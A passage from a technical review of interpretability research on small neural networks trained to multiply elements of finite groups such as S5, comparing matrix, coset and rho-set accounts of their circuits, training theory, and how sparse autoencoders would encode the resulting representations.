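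Ordinary matrix multiplication would multiply the matching entries of that row and that column and add up the results to get one entry of the product, the entry that is 1 if xy sends 1 to 5. The neuron instead compares the position of the 1 in the row with its position in the column. Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that the network takes in entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y) and produces entries of ρ(xy), but wrong, at least for this neuron, that it does so by multiplying them.

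The coset account is incomplete too, because it does not explain why each real neuron uses a single irrep even when the cosets of its subgroup would allow a mix of several. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain this. For instance, adding 1 to all the left weights of the example neuron and subtracting 1 from all the right weights leaves every sum unchanged, so the neuron behaves as before, but each list of weights then has a component in the trivial representation as well as the standard one.

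### Interventions on a group without cosets

To test their account more directly, Stander and colleagues edited the trained networks. If their account is right, swapping the left and right embeddings should badly damage performance, because they encode different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of both embeddings should do no damage, because sums that were zero stay zero, while reversing only one should destroy the cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron then separates its coset from everything else on its own. Noise with a positive mean should hurt more than noise with a negative mean, because it activates neurons that should be silent.

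All these predictions came true. But Wu and colleagues then made the same edits to networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Since 53 is prime, the clock has no subgroups apart from {0} and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results, averaged over 128 networks for each group, went in the same directions:

| Edit | Accuracy, S5 | Loss, S5 | Accuracy, clock | Loss, clock |
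|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value in place of ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.002 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

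The swap ruins even a network for addition, where order makes no difference, because training gave the two inputs separate weights. The absolute value had looked like the most specific prediction, and Stander and colleagues cited it as evidence against matrix multiplication. Wu and colleagues explain it differently. ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of its absolute value, and in the circuit they propose, the first half cancels when summed over all the neurons. Using the absolute value therefore doubles the logits, which makes a network that is already right more confident. Doubling the logits roughly squares a small loss, which fits the measurements: 0.071 squared is 0.005, and the S5 loss squared is 4 × 10⁻¹², within about a factor of ten of the measured value.

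The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, but they don't rule out other accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) responds by widening the idea of a coset. It defines approximate cosets, which exist even for addition modulo a prime, as the sets of inputs on which a neuron takes positive values. In this account, the network narrows down the answer by intersecting these sets, much as in the Chinese remainder theorem, where the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a number from 0 to 14. The account covers modular addition under several architectures. It is also harder to distinguish from an account based on irreps, because if a neuron's weights follow a single cosine, its approximate coset is the half of the circle where the cosine is positive.

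### The rho-set circuit

Wu and colleagues looked at which combination of matrix entries each neuron uses. Their circuit starts from a ρ-set B, a finite set of vectors that the irrep ρ permutes, such as the five corners of the simplex for the standard representation. It also needs one fixed vector a. Every ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors from B has its own neuron, with these weights, up to scale:

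- left weight: b·ρ(x)a
- right weight: −a·ρ(y)b′
- output weight: −b·ρ(z)b′

Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's contribution to the logit of z:

f(z | x, y) = −Σ b·ρ(z)b′ ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′],

where the sum runs over all pairs. The example neuron of Stander and colleagues fits this formula. Take a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), b = p₅ and b′ = p₁, where pᵢ is the simplex corner for object i. The product p₅·ρ(x)a is the fifth entry of a after x has permuted it, which is 4 if x sends 1 to 5, 2 if x sends 2 to 5, and so on. The output weight is −4/5 for permutations that send 1 to 5 and 1/5 for all others.

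Both earlier observations follow from the form of the weights. The left weight b·ρ(x)a is a combination of entries of ρ(x), so it lies in the block of a single irrep. It is also constant on cosets. Let h be a permutation in the stabiliser of b, so that ρ(h) leaves b fixed. Because the matrices preserve inner products,

b·ρ(hx)a = ρ(h)⁻¹b·ρ(x)a = b·ρ(x)a.

The left weight is therefore the same for x and hx, so it is constant on the right cosets of the stabiliser. Similarly, the right weight is constant on the left cosets of the stabiliser of b′.

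Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function that lies in one irrep and is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup has this form. Neither property is enough by itself. The standard character lies in one irrep but reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. A function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but always has a component in the trivial representation. For a single list of weights, then, the third account is equivalent to the first two combined. It adds that all the neurons of an irrep share the vector a, that the output weights follow from the input weights, and that every pair of vectors has a neuron.

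These relations explain why the circuit works. Fix x and y, and replace b by ρ(x)b and b′ by ρ(y)⁻¹b′ throughout the sum. Because ρ only permutes the members of B, the sum still runs over the same pairs. The matrices inside the ReLU cancel, leaving

f(z | x, y) = −Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ ReLU[a·(b − b′)].

The logit now depends on the inputs x and y and the candidate answer z only through w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. The correct answer therefore gets the same logit for all 14,400 input pairs, and wrong answers with the same w also get the same logit as each other.

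For the five-point set the sum simplifies further. Apart from a constant, the logit is

−Σ ReLU(a_w(j) − a_j),

summed over the five objects j, where a_j is the j-th entry of a and w(j) is the place to which w sends j. When w is the identity, every term is zero. For any other w the total is negative, provided that the five entries of a are all different. If two entries are equal, swapping the corresponding objects costs nothing and the circuit cannot tell the two answers apart.

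With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the penalty is the total distance that w moves the objects 1 to 5 along a line. The swap (12) costs 2 and the swap (15) costs 8. A character has the same value at both swaps, so the circuit and the matrix algorithm give different logits, although both choose the right answer. For these evenly spaced entries, the standard character accounts for only 53% of the variance in the circuit's output. This may partly explain why characters explained so little of the logits in some of the networks of Chughtai and colleagues.

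The sign representation, whose ρ-set is {+1, −1}, needs only two neurons. One is active when x is even and y is odd, and the other when x is odd and y is even. The output bias, a fixed number added to each logit, supplies the remaining term.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that a wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a description of what each neuron does, and return an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the description is false, so a bad description can put the guaranteed accuracy below the network's true accuracy, but never above it. They call the result a compact proof when computing the guarantee takes less time than running the network on every input.

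For the ρ-set account, the program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network in which every neuron has exactly the weights that the formula requires.
2. It computes the margin by which the idealised network's logit for the correct answer exceeds all the others. Because the logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, checking one input pair is enough.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
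4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. On those pairs, the real network must be right.

The team trained 100 networks on S5. Running every input pair took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and confirmed 100% accuracy. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed a mean accuracy of 50.4%. It guaranteed close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The mean guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks that matched the ρ-set account on inspection, and close to 0% for the other 45.

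In some of those 45, the vector a differed from neuron to neuron, which invalidates the change of variables. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Other networks lacked neurons for some of the pairs (b, b′). The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as an integral can be estimated from a limited number of points. Neither case is fully explained. In the networks that did match, replacing all the weights with their idealised values lowered the loss every time, so the departures from the formula were noise and not part of the mechanism.

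The coset program's guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the coset account. It allows many choices of five values that make the left and right weights cancel in the right places, and some of these also leave the sum close to zero in the wrong places. It also barely constrains the size of the output weights and doesn't constrain the bias at all. The program had to allow for the worst case in all of these, and the possible error in the logits far exceeded the margin. The researchers also trained networks without a bias to give the coset program a better chance, but the result was the same. The matrix account did not yield a useful guarantee either, because it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

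A guarantee of 0% accuracy does not refute an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of theirs may have been needlessly pessimistic. They prove that a coset network would reach perfect accuracy under stronger assumptions about the weights, but their trained networks did not meet those assumptions closely. The time saved is modest and excludes the work of finding the description. One step of that search was unstable, so they ran it several times for each network and kept the best result. Their attempts to bound the loss instead of the accuracy produced no useful bounds.

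Even so, the dispute about single neurons in these S5 networks is largely over. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined, including the 45 they could not explain, had neurons that each involved only one irrep and were constant on cosets. No one yet knows how the neurons in those 45 networks combine to give the right answer.

### Two groups with the same characters

In 2026 one researcher tried to separate the matrix and coset accounts by training the same small transformer on two groups with identical character tables. Any difference in the results would have to come from something that characters do not capture. Both groups have 104 elements. The dihedral group consists of the 52 rotations and 52 reflections of a regular 52-gon. The dicyclic group also contains a cycle of 52 elements, but its other 52 elements each square to the half-turn instead of the identity. It therefore has only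 one element of order two, while the dihedral group has 53.

The dihedral group and the dicyclic group each have four one-dimensional irreps and 25 two-dimensional ones. In the dihedral group, all 25 are of real type. In the dicyclic group, 12 are of real type and 13 are of quaternionic type. A network with real weights needs four dimensions for a single copy of a quaternionic irrep.

The researcher published first results and later a follow-up with more runs, which changed one of the conclusions:

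| Measurement | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that generalised, first report | 35 of 38 | 29 of 38 |
| Runs that generalised, follow-up | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Mean training passes until then, follow-up | about 22,000 | about 40,000 |
| Runs stuck in memorisation, follow-up | 0 | 17 |
| Matrix-level gap, first report (27 paired runs) | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| Matrix-level gap, follow-up (105 paired runs) | 0.063 | 0.038 |

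The matrix-level gap is the share of the variance in the logits that the full matrices explain beyond what their traces explain. In the first report, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.25), and the researcher concluded that there was none. With 105 pairs it was significant (p = 0.0019), and it appeared again in networks with one hidden layer and no attention. But the difference is small and depends partly on a few dihedral runs with very large gaps. It is also in the opposite direction to the researcher's prediction, and nobody has explained why. A positive gap is expected in either group, since the ρ-set circuit also gives different logits to elements with the same character.

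To test the coset account, the researcher trained linear probes on the activations to predict which coset the product belonged to. The probes often reached 100% accuracy, but so did a baseline that used only the four or five irreps the network had concentrated on, and on average the probes did no better than this baseline. The researcher takes this to rule out any advantage for the coset account.

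That conclusion is too strong. If the neurons have the form that Wu and colleagues describe, they are constant on cosets and also lie entirely within the network's irreps, so a probe should find nothing extra. The experiment also covered only the seven normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets coincide. Apart from the parity neurons, the circuits of Stander and colleagues rely on subgroups that are not normal. In the dihedral group, no two-element subgroup generated by a reflection is normal.

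The dicyclic group allows a sharper test, which the experiment did not include. Every nontrivial subgroup except the one with 13 elements contains the single element of order two. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup containing that element has the same value at g and at g times the element. To distinguish the two, a network that relied entirely on exact cosets would therefore need neurons that are constant on the cosets of the 13-element subgroup. Measuring the coset concentration of each neuron would show whether the network has such neurons.

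The clearest result is that the dicyclic group took nearly twice as long to learn as the dihedral group and failed more often, which neither account of the finished network predicts. In 94 of the 105 paired runs, the weights concentrated on the quaternionic irreps no earlier than on the real ones, with a median delay of about 10,500 passes. In the networks without attention, every dicyclic run eventually generalised but took about three times as long as the dihedral runs. The networks may have been too narrow for the extra dimensions of the quaternionic irreps. This would explain why the two groups took about equally long in four preliminary runs per group with networks four times as wide.

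All of this comes from one person's study of a single pair of groups, whose irreps have at most two dimensions. The first report also describes training a network on a group of 125 elements with five-dimensional irreps. After a million passes, the network memorised its training data but reached a test accuracy of only about 11%, where guessing would give 0.8%. Shorter runs of 80,000 passes, with stronger weight decay and more training data, reached 15% at best. Training on a group with four-dimensional irreps had also failed, but preliminary runs in the follow-up suggest that networks do generalise on groups with irreps of dimension three and four when they train on a larger part of the table.

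Limited width may again have caused the five-dimensional failure. The group has an odd number of elements, so its five-dimensional irreps are of complex type. The full block of one irrep and its conjugate takes up 50 real dimensions, and the transformer's activations had only 64. Networks trained on S5 regularly generalise with irreps of dimension four and five, so large irreps are not an obstacle in themselves.

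## What does one neuron hold, and which representations get learned?

A neuron outputs a single number for each pair of permutations, while an irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries. The standard representation of S5 has dimension 4, so a neuron that uses it could give a separate coefficient to each of the 16 entries in each of its three lists of weights (for the left input, the right input and the output), but trained neurons have much simpler weights.

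### One coordinate of one moving point

Every function in an irrep's matrix-entry block has the form f(g) = tr(Aρ(g)), where A is a d by d matrix of coefficients. For d = 3, A has nine entries. It has rank one if it equals abᵀ for two vectors a and b, so that its rows are all multiples of the same row. With a = (3, 1, 0) and b = (1, 0, 2), for example, the rows of A are

- 3, 0, 6
- 1, 0, 2
- 0, 0, 0

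and the function is

tr(Aρ(g)) = 3ρ₁₁ + ρ₁₂ + 6ρ₃₁ + 2ρ₃₂ = b·ρ(g)a.

The matrix ρ(g) moves the point a, and the function gives the moved point's coordinate along b, up to scale. In three dimensions, a and b have five free numbers rather than six, because doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. In four dimensions, a rank-one matrix has seven free numbers, compared with 16 for a general matrix.

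The left weights in the ρ-set circuit have exactly this form. Wu and colleagues found this form empirically. They fitted full coefficient matrices A, B and C to a neuron's left, right and output weights, and a single rank-one term accounted for nearly all of each matrix. They also found that C was close to a positive multiple of BA, as they had guessed from earlier work on modular addition. For irreps of real type, both patterns held in every group they examined.

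Three vectors then determine a neuron up to scale. If A = abᵀ and B = caᵀ, the product BA is a multiple of cbᵀ, and the weights are

- left: b·ρ(x)a
- right: a·ρ(y)c
- output: b·ρ(z)c

In the ρ-set circuit, c is the negative of the vector b′.

### The rank-one theorem

He and colleagues proved that training produces this structure in a simplified network. Each neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, so it contributes

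w(z)[u(x) + v(y)]²

to the logit of z, up to a fixed scale. The network trains on the whole multiplication table. The three weight lists u, v and w start as independent random vectors of length one, and training changes only their directions. It follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The scale is small enough that the network starts out assigning almost equal probability to every answer, and the theorem replaces the cross-entropy loss with an approximation that is accurate in this regime.

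With probability one over the random start, every neuron then approaches a state with three properties:

- Its coefficients vanish outside one nontrivial irrep and the complex conjugate of that irrep.
- The coefficient matrices A, B and C in that irrep have rank one.
- Up to positive factors, C = BA, A = B\*C and B = CA\*, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose.

On a clock, each of the three matrices is a single complex number, and the last property only requires the output phase to be the sum of the two input phases. Wu and colleagues had already reported the rank-one structure in ReLU networks, although He and colleagues present it as a new discovery. Their proof that training leads to this structure is new.

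The reason lies in a quantity that the approximate loss rewards,

E = sum over nontrivial irreps of d · tr(C\*BA),

which measures how far the neuron raises the correct logit above the average logit. Suppose A, B and C each have length one, counting a matrix as a list of numbers. Aligned rank-one matrices give a trace of 1. Spreading the weight evenly over all directions, with A = B = C = I/√d, gives only 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.5 in four. Dividing the weight equally between two irreps of the same dimension also costs something, because E is cubic in the weights: the total falls from 1 to 2 × (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71.

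The proof shows that gradient flow increases E on a product of three spheres, and classifies the points where it could stop. At points with negative E, the differences in size between the three matrices would have to grow without limit. This is impossible on a sphere unless those differences started at zero, which has probability zero for a random start. The same argument excludes points where only the trivial representation remains. At every other unwanted stopping point, including those with higher rank or several irreps, E increases in some direction. He and colleagues extend a known theorem about gradient descent to show that almost no starting points flow to these points. This leaves only the rank-one states with a single irrep (and its conjugate).

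The theorem describes the limit of infinite time, but the approximate loss is guaranteed to track the real one only for a fixed, finite time. The approximation also removes all interaction between neurons, because the approximate loss is a sum of one term per neuron.

### The group with 21 elements

To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained a network on the group of maps t → at + b modulo 7, with a equal to 1, 2 or 4. Its complex irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, whose squares sum to the group's order, 21. In one of the three-dimensional irreps, the map t → t + 1 becomes a diagonal matrix with entries ω, ω² and ω⁴, where ω = exp(2πi/7), and t → 2t permutes the three coordinates cyclically. The other three-dimensional irrep is its complex conjugate. This group makes it possible to test matrix-valued coefficients and irreps of complex type together, which neither clocks nor S5 allows.

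The researchers plotted the coefficients of the 20 leading neurons. Each neuron had weight in one irrep and its conjugate and almost none elsewhere. During training, the ratio of the second-largest to the largest singular value fell towards zero, which means the matrices approached rank one. The cosine similarity between each matrix and the product of the other two rose towards 1, but the formula takes the absolute value of the cosine, so it doesn't show whether the factor is positive. Accuracy reached 100%, but the network had trained on the whole table, so this experiment does not test generalisation.

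Preliminary results from Wu and colleagues on ReLU networks agree. When they wrote complex irreps as real matrices of twice the size, the coefficient matrices had rank close to two, which is the rank a rank-one complex matrix has after this conversion. For quaternionic irreps, they found rank four.

### The feature belongs to a population

A single neuron therefore cannot hold a feature of dimension three or more. If b is the simplex corner p₅, the left weight gives one coordinate of the point ρ(x)a. Locating that point in four dimensions takes at least four neurons with linearly independent b vectors. The main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues had 119 neurons for the standard representation.

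The quadratic network also shows how such a population can multiply matrices when none of its neurons does. He and colleagues leave the full distribution of final states open for non-abelian groups, but symmetry determines part of it for irreps of real type. Rotating the vectors a, b and c separately does not change E, and the random start favours no direction. The final vectors of each neuron are therefore independent and uniformly random in direction. Multiplying the cross term of the square by the output weight gives

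2[b·ρ(x)a][a·ρ(y)c][b·ρ(z)c].

The average of aaᵀ over all directions of a is I/d, so averaging over neurons that share b and c but differ in a turns the first two factors into b·ρ(xy)c/d. This is an entry of the product matrix in suitable coordinates. Averaging over b and c as well gives 2/d³ times the character of xyz⁻¹. The remaining terms of the square contain b or c only once and average to zero.

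A very wide quadratic network thus implements the matrix algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues. This fits a theorem by Morwani and others, which Wu and colleagues cite. According to the theorem, the quadratic network with the largest margin between right and wrong answers must match what Chughtai and colleagues observed.

In the ReLU networks that matched the ρ-set account, by contrast, the neurons share a and their b vectors form a ρ-set. Neurons that evolve independently from random starts could not produce this arrangement. A random b also has no stabiliser beyond the identity, so the weights in the idealised quadratic network would not be constant on cosets. The theorem explains the shape of one neuron's weights but not the finite ρ-sets.

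Wu and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation for the shared a. Sharing a gives every input pair the same margin, a property that any solution with the largest possible margin must have. In the networks where a varied, the a vectors still lay in a two-dimensional subspace, and nobody has explained why.

### Fifty networks trained on S5

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5 with different random seeds and counted which irreps appeared in the logits. The sign and the standard representation appeared most often. The sign-twisted standard representation and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at about equal rates. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Most networks learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more.

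Networks often learned five-dimensional irreps. Of the two four-dimensional irreps, they preferred the standard representation to its product with the sign representation, even though the product gives better performance for the same total size of weights. The researchers had expected neither result. The four-dimensional irreps are the smallest that distinguish all 120 permutations, so the researchers thought a network would not need anything larger and would have no reason to prefer one of the two over the other.

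The quadratic theory does not predict these counts either. A neuron's highest possible E is proportional to 1/√d for irreps of real type, which favours small irreps. But when He and colleagues trained a wide network on S4, the larger irreps took a larger share of the neurons. They attribute this to random initialization, which gives each irrep an average share of the weights that grows with the square of its dimension. On S5, the six-dimensional irrep would start with 30% of the weights on average, so it should have been common in the ReLU networks if the same effect applied there.

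The theory also predicts no preference between the standard representation and its twin. The quantity E depends only on the coefficient matrices and their dimensions, so swapping the blocks of two real irreps of equal dimension leaves it unchanged. The preference for the standard representation must come from something the theory leaves out, such as ReLU, weight decay or interaction between neurons.

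### Counting neurons

Wu and colleagues attribute the preference to the size of the smallest ρ-set. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set. The standard representation has a set of five vectors and needs 5² = 25 neurons, while its twin has a set of ten and needs 10² = 100 of the 128 neurons in the hidden layer.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Neurons in the smallest complete circuit | How often networks learned it |
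|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | most often |
| Standard | 4 | 25 | most often |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 36 | less often |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 100 | less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 100 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 400 | never |

Unlike dimension, this explanation separates the two four-dimensional irreps and accounts for the absence of the six-dimensional one, whose circuit would need three times as many neurons as the layer has. Chughtai and colleagues also saw signs of competition for space. Some networks with small hidden layers dropped the sign representation late in training and replaced it with a larger irrep.

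But the neuron count cannot be a strict limit. The first five-dimensional irrep needs about a third as many neurons as the second, yet the two appeared about equally often. One of Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks used the sign representation, both four-dimensional irreps and a five-dimensional one. Complete circuits for all four would need at least 2 + 25 + 100 + 36 = 163 neurons, so at least one circuit in its 128-neuron layer must have been incomplete.

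Wu and colleagues found that incomplete circuits are common. For A5, they doubled the width to 256 and lowered the weight decay to try to get complete circuits, but this had little effect.

Chughtai and colleagues varied the width of their S5 networks from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. This is the most direct evidence against the explanation. A layer of 32 neurons has room for complete sign and standard circuits and little else, while a layer of 256 could also hold the sign-twisted standard irrep and either five-dimensional irrep. If the number of neurons determined which irreps were learned, the counts should have shifted. However, the researchers did not publish counts for each width, and many of the smaller networks failed to generalise, so they could have missed a moderate shift. A small ρ-set may also help in a way that does not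 depend on total width, for example because fewer neurons have to work together before the circuit becomes useful.

### The order of learning

In the S5 runs, networks consistently learned the sign representation first, even small networks that never generalised. They usually learned lower-dimensional irreps before higher-dimensional ones, but not always.

Marchetti and colleagues, whose two-layer networks learn one irrep at a time, derive the order for products of k elements. If every group element has its own input coordinate, as in the S5 networks, the next irrep is the remaining one with the largest score

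1/(Cd)^((k−1)/2),

where C is 1 for irreps of real type and 2 for irreps of complex type. For other encodings, the score also depends on how strongly the encoding contains each irrep. Applied to S5, the formula gives:

| Irreps of S5 | Two elements | Three elements | Five elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both four-dimensional | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Both five-dimensional | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
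| Six-dimensional | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.028 |

With two elements, the higher-dimensional irreps have similar scores. Marchetti and colleagues suggest this is why Chughtai and colleagues found no strict order of learning. The theory does predict that the sign representation is learned first, but it gives the standard representation and its twin the same score.

The researchers tested the prediction on the symmetries of a triangle, which have one nontrivial one-dimensional irrep and one two-dimensional irrep. The delay between learning the two grew as the sequence length k rose from 2 to 5. But they also increased the size of the starting weights with each increase in k, and used a lower learning rate for k = 2 than for the rest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sequence length. In their other experiments, they usually gave low-dimensional irreps more weight in the encoding to separate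 the stages clearly, so the order of learning in those runs is not independent evidence.

This order does not conflict with the result of He and colleagues that large irreps attract more neurons on S4. In that experiment the weight vectors have a fixed length, and the count records where each neuron ends up. Marchetti and colleagues let the weights grow and ask which irrep takes off first. Neither setting matches the networks trained on S5:

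| | S5 networks | He and colleagues | Marchetti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | square | polynomial of degree k |
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy, approximated for small logits | mean squared error |
| Training data | 40% of the table | whole table | all sequences |
| Size of weights | limited by weight decay | fixed during the first stage | starts near zero and grows |

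The choice of loss affects which irreps a network needs. With mean squared error, the network must reproduce the exact encoding of the product, so it needs every irrep in that encoding. With cross-entropy, it only has to give the right answer the highest logit, so one irrep that distinguishes all the permutations is enough. The theory of Marchetti and colleagues can therefore rank the six-dimensional irrep last, but it cannot explain why networks never learn it. Marchetti and colleagues also tested ReLU, though only on cyclic groups, and found a similar order of learning.

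### How many neurons does exact multiplication need?

Marchetti and colleagues also give a width that is sufficient to compute products exactly:

(k + 1) · 2ᵏ · (sum of dᵏ⁺¹ over the nontrivial irreps, counting conjugates once).

For two elements of S5, the sum of cubes is 1 + 64 + 64 + 125 + 125 + 216 = 595, and the formula gives 7,140 neurons. For three elements it gives 97,888. It covers every polynomial activation and type of irrep, so it is generous for S5. All the irreps of S5 are of real type, which removes the factor k + 1, and with a pure square two neurons are enough for each product of two numbers, because

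(s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st.

This leaves 2 × 595 = 1,190 neurons, still more than nine times the 128 in the trained networks.

The cubes come from matrix multiplication. Each of the d² entries in a product of two d by d matrices is a sum of d products, so the textbook method uses d³ multiplications. The smallest possible number of multiplications, called the tensor rank of matrix multiplication, can be lower. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven multiplications are enough for 2 by 2 matrices, where the textbook method uses eight. His method multiplies combinations of entries such as A₁₁ + A₂₂, whose coefficient matrix has rank two.

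A network whose neurons all have rank-one coefficients cannot use this shortcut. Matrix multiplication can be written as an array with six indices, two for each coefficient matrix, and this array can be rearranged into an identity matrix with d³ rows. Each rank-one neuron adds a rank-one matrix to that arrangement, so an exact computation needs at least d³ such neurons, which is 64 for the standard representation. Rank one is the best state for a single neuron in the theory of He and colleagues, but a network made only of such neurons cannot use the fewest possible multiplications.

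The ρ-set circuit for the standard representation has only 25 neurons because it only has to give the right answer the highest logit, not compute the exact product matrix. The construction by Marchetti and colleagues, which does compute exact products, is therefore only partly equivalent to the ρ-sets of Wu and colleagues. Marchetti and colleagues call the two essentially equivalent because both use rank-one matrices. But a ρ-set must also be a finite set of vectors that the group permutes, and the exact construction uses the coordinate axes instead. The standard representation has four axes, while its smallest ρ-set has five vectors.

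## What does a sparse autoencoder do with such a subspace?

The researchers who reverse-engineered these networks knew which group to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only activation vectors, and it has to rebuild each one from a few atoms with non-negative coefficients. For S5, we can work out by hand which dictionaries rebuild the vectors exactly and what sparsity penalty each dictionary incurs.

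### Exact codes for S5

Suppose a layer holds the full 16-dimensional block of the standard representation, so each of the 120 permutations is a separate point. In the 5 by 5 picture, each point is a permutation matrix minus the average of all 120 permutation matrices, which has 1/5 in every entry. The SAE's learned offset can subtract this average, which leaves only the standard representation. All 120 points are then at distance 2 from the origin.

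Every 5×5 permutation matrix is a sum of five matrices that each contain a single 1. Projecting one of these onto the block gives a vector of length 4/5, and the five projected vectors add up to the point. A dictionary of 25 unit-length atoms, one for each statement of the form "i goes to j", can therefore rebuild every permutation without error. Each permutation activates five atoms with coefficient 4/5, so the total activation is 4.

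With 120 atoms, the SAE can act as a lookup table, with one atom in the direction of each permutation. Each permutation then activates only its own atom, with coefficient 2. No dictionary can bring the total activation below 2, because each permutation's vector has length 2 and the lengths of its pieces must add up to at least that.

Other exact codes are possible too:

| Dictionary | Atoms | Active at a time | Total activation |
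|---|---|---|---|
| 16 perpendicular axes, with a positive and a negative atom for each | 32 | up to 16 | about 6.5 |
| "i goes to j", leaving out one object | 20 | 4 | 5.06 |
| "i goes to j", all objects | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Destinations of 1 and 2 together, of 3 and 4 together, and of 5 | 45 | 3 | 3.13 |
| Destinations of 1 and 2 together, and of 3, 4 and 5 together | 80 | 2 | 2.64 |
| One atom per permutation | 120 | 1 | 2 |

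The first row of the table is an average over randomly oriented axes. The 20-atom code works because the destinations of four objects determine the fifth. It activates fewer atoms than the 25-atom code but has a larger total activation, so it could suit an SAE that limits the number of active atoms but not one that penalises total activation. From the 25-atom code down to the last row, each wider dictionary has fewer active atoms and a smaller total activation. An SAE with enough atoms therefore reaches its lowest loss with the lookup table, although gradient descent may stop at a worse dictionary.

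Much of a trained network's embedding weight should lie in this block. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on S5 and measured how much of the embeddings' squared weight lay in the block of one four-dimensional irrep, either the standard representation or its product with the sign. The median was 0.905, compared with about 0.133 at random initialisation, so most of what an SAE trained on such embeddings reconstructs would lie in the block. When they confined the embeddings and output weights to such a block from the start, the median number of steps before the network generalised fell from 64,050 to 150.

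But the weights may occupy only part of the block. In the networks that matched the account of Wu and colleagues, the left-input weights occupied a single four-dimensional copy of the irrep, where input x sits at ρ(x)a. Five atoms, one along each corner of the simplex, are enough to represent these points. If a is (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), adding 4 to every entry leaves the point unchanged, because the five corner vectors sum to zero. The coefficients are then proportional to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, in an order that depends on x. The strength of the atom for place 3 therefore shows which object x has put there, not the intensity of a concept.

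### What the atoms leave out

The permutations that send i to j form a coset, so each of the 25 atoms indicates membership of a coset, much as the coset neurons do. Each atom has a short, accurate label, and one could read directly from the code where the network places object 3.

No single atom, however, represents how the group acts. If "1 goes to 3" is active, multiplying on the left by the swap (34) turns it off and turns on "1 goes to 4". The same multiplication leaves "1 goes to 2" unchanged. This rule involves all five atoms for object 1, and it applies in the same way to the atoms for the other four objects. The SAE's code is a list of 25 separate coefficients, which doesn't show that the atoms form a 5 by 5 grid or that multiplication acts on the whole grid at once.

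The lookup table hides even more of the group's structure than the 25-atom code does. In the 25-atom code, two permutations share one active atom for each object they send to the same place, so permutations that differ by a swap share three of their five active atoms. In the lookup table, no two permutations share an active atom, so a swap changes the code as much as a five-cycle does.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a related mismatch in language. When researchers made controlled changes to meaning, the resulting changes in the set of active atoms did not match the conceptual changes people see. Overlap between sets of active atoms also matched human conceptual structure less closely than cosine similarity did.

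The directions of the atoms still encode the missing relations, but a researcher who reads only the labels of active atoms won't see them. In the 25-atom code, two atoms with the same object or the same destination have cosine −1/4, and all other pairs have cosine 1/16, so the cosines are enough to reconstruct the grid. In the lookup table, each atom has cosine 1/2 with the atoms for the ten permutations one swap away.

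*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from Apollo Research, argues more generally that even a perfect list of SAE features, with perfect labels, would fail to explain an activation space if it left out where the feature vectors lie. Its main example is the circle on which language models place the days of the week in order. The dictionary's full matrix of directions would supply the missing information, but according to the post, nobody understands such a matrix any better than the network's own weights. The post also invites examples of spaces that an SAE reconstructs perfectly but that are best understood in some other way, and the S5 block is one, at least in theory.

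### Continuous orbits need more and more atoms

The lookup table for S5 is complete at 120 atoms. An orbit of a continuous group has no such limit, because there is always another point between two atoms. Covering a k-dimensional orbit with atoms that each respond to a small region, known as tiling, takes a number of atoms that grows as the k-th power of the resolution. Dividing the size of each orbit by the size of a small square or cubic cell gives rough counts:

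| Orbit | Dimension of orbit | Atoms 10° apart | Atoms 5° apart | Atoms for positive and negative coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 36 | 72 | 4 |
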